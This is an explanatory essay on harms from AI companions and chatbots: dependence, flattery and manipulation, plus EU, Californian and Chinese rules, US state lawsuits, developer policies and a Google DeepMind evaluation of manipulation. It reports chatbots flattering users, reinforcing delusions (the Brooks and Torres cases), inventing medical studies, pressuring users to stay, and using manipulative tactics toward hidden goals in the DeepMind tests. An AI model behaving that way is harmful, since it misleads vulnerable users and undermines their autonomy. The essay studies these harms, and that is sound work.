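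Knox and colleagues examine three other features in detail: anxious or jealous behaviour, a tendency to make users feel protective, and the risk that the company will discontinue the product. They present most of the links between these features and harm as hypotheses for others to test. They also accept that companions may improve people's mood, independence and relationships with others.

A user might value some of the same features. A companion that never leaves could comfort a housebound widow who has lost most of her friends. Tessa may also enjoy feeling needed. The best reply on her behalf is that bad features are a reason to improve the app rather than end the relationship. Developers could give companions a gentler way to part. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, eventually found a partner and moved away instead of dying.

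Knox and colleagues would accept much of this reply, because they compare each companion with a more responsibly designed one as well as with having no companion. On the invented numbers from the first section, Tessa is better off than she would be with no AI but worse off than she would be with a better-designed partner. But they don't count merely failing to benefit someone as harm. A partner that sulks whenever she goes out does her some harm, while one that just never suggests going out may only be less helpful than it could be.

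### Losing the capacity for friendship

Friends disagree with us, need things at inconvenient times and sometimes tell us we have behaved badly. Manzini and colleagues worry that people who get used to a partner that does none of this will stop questioning themselves and expect the same ease from other people. They quote a woman who liked her Replika because she didn't have to deal with his family or friends: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Muldoon and Parke think such users may lose the skills that human relationships require.

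The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that AI reduces contact with people, because none of the studies above tested whether users became worse at listening, compromising or apologising. AI could also improve these skills. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites users who say that companions help them rehearse ways of coping and stay calm with other people. A shy man who practises difficult conversations with an AI may be more willing to have them with his brother.

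Even if Tessa's social skills are intact, there is another objection. Friendship is good partly because it lets us help someone, and as far as anyone knows, her partner has no needs that she can meet. She could answer that no single relationship provides everything. She may look after her niece on Saturdays and want only comfort and conversation from her partner. She also knows that her partner is software, so she isn't like the deceived businessman whose wife only pretends to love him. Her answer is a good one only if her partner hasn't replaced all the other people in her life.

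### Judging the happy user

Manzini and colleagues bring these considerations together by asking whether a relationship with an AI violates any of four values that make human relationships appropriate. They intend this as a minimum standard, which leaves people free to decide what they want from an AI.

**Benefit.** Burdens that consistently outweigh the benefits count against a relationship. Tessa says she is happy, and if that lasts and she copes well with the rest of her life, her relationship passes this test.

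**Flourishing.** A good relationship leaves people room to become who they want to be. Manzini and colleagues don't think everyone must use AI for self-improvement, so if Tessa is content as she is, her AI partner needn't push her to change. But if she hopes to have children with someone one day, her evenings with the app may use up time she will later wish she had back.

**Autonomy.** Tessa should be able to make free and informed choices, including the choice to leave. Manzini and colleagues say that developers shouldn't deliberately create emotional dependence, for example by having a companion claim that it missed the user.

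**Care.** An AI can't care for Tessa if caring requires feeling concern, so Manzini and colleagues place the duty of care on the developer. A company that invites people to depend on it should understand their needs and protect them if it has to close the service. Luka's users had reason to complain about a lack of care, and Tessa might too if her app's maker has no plan to protect her if the app closes.

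The framework applies standards for human relationships to AI, which is a weakness because some people choose an AI to get something different. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their values come from Western philosophy. But the framework usefully separates Tessa's situation from the company's conduct, since she may be doing well even if the company runs the relationship irresponsibly.

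On what we know so far, Tessa's attachment isn't harming her, at least compared with having no AI partner. Several facts could change that verdict:

- **Lost friendships.** If she has stopped seeing people she still misses, she has lost something by her own standards. If she had few friends before she downloaded the app, it may have cost her much less.
- **Inability to stop.** She could try two weeks without the app, as the volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did. Missing her partner would be normal. If she kept going back after deciding not to, and her work or sleep was suffering, that would be much better evidence of addiction than a high score on a questionnaire.
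- **Profit from distress.** If her partner begs her to stay when she tries to cancel, or offers a paid upgrade when she is upset, the company is using her attachment against her. Her happiness would then be weaker evidence that she is free to leave.
- **Better options.** If she would prefer a human partner but has given up hope of finding one, her contentment may be an adaptive preference.
- **Costs to others.** If she neglects a child or an ill parent to spend time with the app, the relationship is harming someone even if it isn't harming her.

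Tessa could find out some of this by telling her AI partner that she is going away with friends for a weekend. If the app wishes her a good trip, she has less cause for concern than if it asks whether she still loves it.

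## How do laws and AI developers draw the line?

Tessa can test her own AI partner, but regulators and developers can't do this for each of millions of users, so they need general rules about products and conversations. Most of these rules draw on the wellbeing and autonomy tests, but they differ in how much damage they require before they apply.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), is harmful manipulation. It has four main elements, and a practice is illegal only if all of them are present:

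- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Distorted behaviour:** the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" what people do.
- **Impaired decision:** it works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- **Significant harm:** the result causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

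The article therefore applies only when a technique fails both the autonomy test and the wellbeing test. The baseline is what the person would have decided without the technique.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the prohibition as covering manipulation that nobody intended. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers reward them. The flattery that misled Owen could have arisen this way. But the guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions, and the maker of Owen's chatbot would probably argue that the flattery was incidental.

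A similar exemption could exclude a much clearer injury from the ban: the stroke of the woman who stopped taking her heart medicine because of studies a chatbot had invented. Under the guidelines, a system that makes things up by accident may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about errors, built in safeguards, and neither intended nor deployed the system for sensitive uses such as health. A general-purpose chatbot might meet those conditions.

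Authorities normally judge whether a technique impairs decisions by its effect on an average member of the group it targets, an idea from consumer law. When the influence is highly personalised, they may look at its effect on particular people instead. With a chatbot, for example, praise that has little effect on most people might keep someone prone to mania awake all night. The EU's top court has held that even accurate information can distort a consumer's decision, depending on how a company presents it. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

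Under the guidelines, a technique that impairs how people form beliefs is banned only if it also leads them to do something harmful. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. For example, a companion app could make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

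The ban might not cover Ingrid's case even if the chatbot gave her a one-sided picture of her family and made her worse at weighing reasons. If she is healthy, solvent and content, significant harm would be hard to show.

### Is "subliminal" too narrow?

Early drafts of the article mentioned only subliminal techniques. In psychology, a stimulus is subliminal if it affects what people do without their being aware of it. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) argued that a ban limited to such stimuli would achieve little. Their effects are weak, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger only actions that a person already intends. The same sound can also be subliminal for a tired driver but audible to an alert one.

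Most of the influence that worries people is visible. Uber, for example, encouraged drivers to keep working with messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40". A driver can read every word and still not notice that Uber chose the target to make stopping feel like a loss. Bermúdez and colleagues proposed interpreting "subliminal" more broadly, while others wanted to change the text. Legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the text, which answers most of the objection that "subliminal" leaves out visible influence.

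They did not adopt a more ambitious proposal from *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website. It recommended counting "harm to one's time" and "harm to one's autonomy" as harms in their own right. That would protect Ingrid without proof that she was ill or poorer. But almost anything absorbing, including a good novel, takes up time that people might have spent differently, so a regulator would need some way to tell which apps are manipulative.

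### Rules for companion chatbots

California regulates companion chatbots separately, through a law its governor signed in October 2025. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As signed, it requires operators to do three main things:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
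- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for damages. The notices serve autonomy, and the suicide procedure protects wellbeing when the risk is most urgent. The law does not limit how dependent an adult may become on a chatbot. It would do little for Owen, an adult who knows that his chatbot is software and has not mentioned suicide.

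In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that went much further. Under the draft, companies could not design such services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make people addicted. They would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. They would also have to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

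The draft mainly applies the wellbeing test, though its references to addiction draw on the disorder test. It also uses shared norms, because it requires training data to fit "core socialist values". The state chose these norms, so they have the same weakness as the Soviet diagnoses. The draft might still miss someone who chats for only 20 minutes a day but stops taking her medicine on the chatbot's advice, since she is neither distressed nor dependent.

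The two-hour reminder shows how hard it is to set a threshold for dependence. Tessa might talk to her partner for two hours every evening and see her friends at weekends, while a lonelier user might stop after an hour and see nobody.

### What the American states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, relying on consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing their delusions. The states want financial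 penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" but that it has built protections for young people that many competitors lack. It also told reporters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't address the most serious allegations, which concern a small number of people who talked to it far more than average. The timing of the incidents may help OpenAI more. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August, when the company released a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states doubt that this version is any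 safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out one state's case in detail, including the experience of Allan Brooks, which was much like Owen's. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". It said his ideas could break modern cryptography and told him to warn government agencies. It also advised him to buy a subscription so that they could develop the theory, and he bought one. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no and assured him that he was not hallucinating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

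Brooks has also sued OpenAI himself. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) describes a man with no previous mental illness who suffered a mental health crisis and "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm". The injury his lawyers allege is therefore what happened to him because he believed his false theory, not the belief itself.

Florida's complaint comes closest to treating a changed belief as an injury when it describes Eugene Torres, an accountant. ChatGPT convinced him that he was one of a group of souls sent into "false systems to wake them up from within", and told him that he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly. The complaint mentions no physical or financial injury to him, but it uses his story as evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, rather than as a separate claim for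 the loss of true beliefs.

Florida also says that users have lost critical thinking skills, which would be a loss of autonomy even if they felt fine. News accounts of the other eight suits describe delusions alongside dangerous advice and violence. None of these sources describes a claim based only on changed belief.

Consumer law does cover one kind of false belief, a customer's mistaken belief about the product. Florida argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew otherwise. It also argues that ChatGPT causes substantial harms that outweigh its benefits and that the public can't reasonably avoid. If the company had warned Owen honestly and he had carried on, the first argument would not help him but the second still might, although a court would have to weigh his losses against what millions of others gain.

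Some of the evidence in Florida's complaint is weaker than its wording suggests. To show that heavy use is harmful, the complaint cites the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, which couldn't establish whether long chats caused loneliness or loneliness caused long chats. The complaint also faults ChatGPT for being able to take the place of a friend or romantic partner. There is a strong case for protecting a teenager who mistakes ChatGPT for a conscious being, but this argument would also count Tessa as a victim, even though she knows what she is paying for.

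### Why hold the company responsible?

A company might object that users write half of every conversation. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) reply by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of young men killing themselves as its hero does. Goethe could not see how each reader reacted or change copies already sold. The makers of an online game can watch for patterns of abuse and update the rules. AI companies can monitor individual conversations, change a chatbot's personality and block certain replies, as Luka did when it restricted Replika's erotic role-play.

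From this, Voinea and colleagues argue as follows:

1. People have a duty to take reasonable steps against harm if a prudent person could foresee it and they are able to prevent it.
2. AI companies can foresee some kinds of harm, both from how they design chatbots and from the conversations they monitor.
3. They can reduce these harms, even though they can't predict or control every reply.
4. They are therefore morally responsible when they fail to take reasonable steps and foreseeable harm follows.

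OpenAI's weekly estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania supports the second step, at least for harm that shows in what people write. The argument is weaker in Ingrid's case. A company could notice that her values were changing but not whether the change was bad for her. To find out, it would also have to read very private conversations, which would intrude on the privacy of users who are doing well.

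Voinea and colleagues think that people treat chatbots as fictional characters, and that companies blur the boundary between fiction and reality by making the chat look like a conversation with a friend. This describes Tessa better than Owen, who is wrong about gravity, not about what he is talking to. But the argument for responsibility can still apply to his case, because it requires only that the company could have foreseen the danger and done something about it.

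### What developers tell their models to do

Developers can set standards for every reply, including those no court would ever examine. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its main document for Claude, directs Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as what they ask for, and not to flatter them or try to get them to use it more. The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Claude may give emotional support, but it should also care whether the person has other people to turn to.

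The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. One warning sign is that Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. This is mostly an autonomy test, combined with concern for wellbeing. It also uses shared norms, drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that lecturing others is disrespectful.

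But a test of endorsement would miss the one-sided version of Ingrid's chats if they had left her grateful for every word.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose December 2025 version forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by leaving out relevant viewpoints. It also instructs models not to flatter users or encourage delusions or mania, and to support people's ties with others instead of fostering isolation or emotional reliance. The rule on delusions and mania involves the disorder test, but a model can apply it without diagnosing anyone. For example, it can acknowledge that Owen is excited and still tell him that his equations are wrong.

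A slow change could happen without breaking these rules. Each reply to Ingrid might be fair and kind on its own, yet eight months of them could leave her with fewer people to talk to. Models also don't always follow written rules. The Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

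Developers therefore also need to measure what their models do. In an evaluation published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. People rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either read slanted information cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The model always had a hidden goal, such as making a risky investment fund look attractive. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

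The researchers measured two things separately. **Propensity** is how often the model's replies contain any of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second AI model counted these, and only in the policy conversations. **Efficacy** is how often people's beliefs or actions move towards the model's goal, whether they switch sides or become surer of a view they already held. People could also sign a petition, or give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

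The researchers compared the groups using an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the outcome after talking to the model ÷ odds of the outcome after reading the cards

In an invented example, if 40 in 100 people switched sides after talking to the model and 25 in 100 did after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 2.

The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% even without those instructions. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on most measures. The model had the most influence on financial choices and the least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

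Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, because the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly. Still, the results show that a developer can't estimate a model's influence by counting the tactics it uses.

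They also can't show that the influence was harmful, because the researchers used any change towards the hidden goal as a stand-in for harm. They did so partly because they thought small effects might add up across a society. By this measure, Colin's move from a conspiracy theory to the truth would count as harm if a developer had given his chatbot that goal.

The propensity measure has the opposite weakness. Flattery is not among the eight tactics, so a chatbot that praised every step of Owen's theory might get a nearly perfect score. Akbulut and colleagues did not test mental health or companionship, but suggest that future evaluations could.

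### Which mistake is worse?

A rule can miss real harm or mistake an unusual but free choice for harm. How much the second mistake matters depends on what happens to the people involved.

| Approach | What can follow | A free choice it might treat as damage |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | A very large fine | An informed adult follows a fitness chatbot's risky training plan |
| California's law | Notices, crisis referrals and damages | A teenager spends a long afternoon writing a story with a chatbot |
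| China's draft | The company assesses the user and intervenes | Tessa talks to her partner every evening |
| State lawsuits | Penalties and a redesigned product | An adult prefers an AI partner to dating |
| Developers' policies | A more cautious reply | Harold wants to enjoy his theory without a physics lesson |
| Google DeepMind's test | A worse score for the model | Colin gives up a false belief |

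The European ban needs a high threshold because a mistaken fine could lead companies to withdraw useful products. It will therefore miss many smaller harms, and some large ones that don't involve a forbidden technique. A developer's policy can apply much earlier. If a chatbot points out a mistake in Harold's calculations, he loses a little pleasure but can carry on with his hobby, and the same reply might save Owen's job.

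That argument supports candour, but not every kind of intervention. A chatbot that refused to discuss gravity with Harold, or a company that reported Tessa's evenings to her family, would take away a choice instead of informing it. Such measures need more evidence about the particular person than an unusual belief or attachment, for example that they have stopped sleeping or are talking about suicide.
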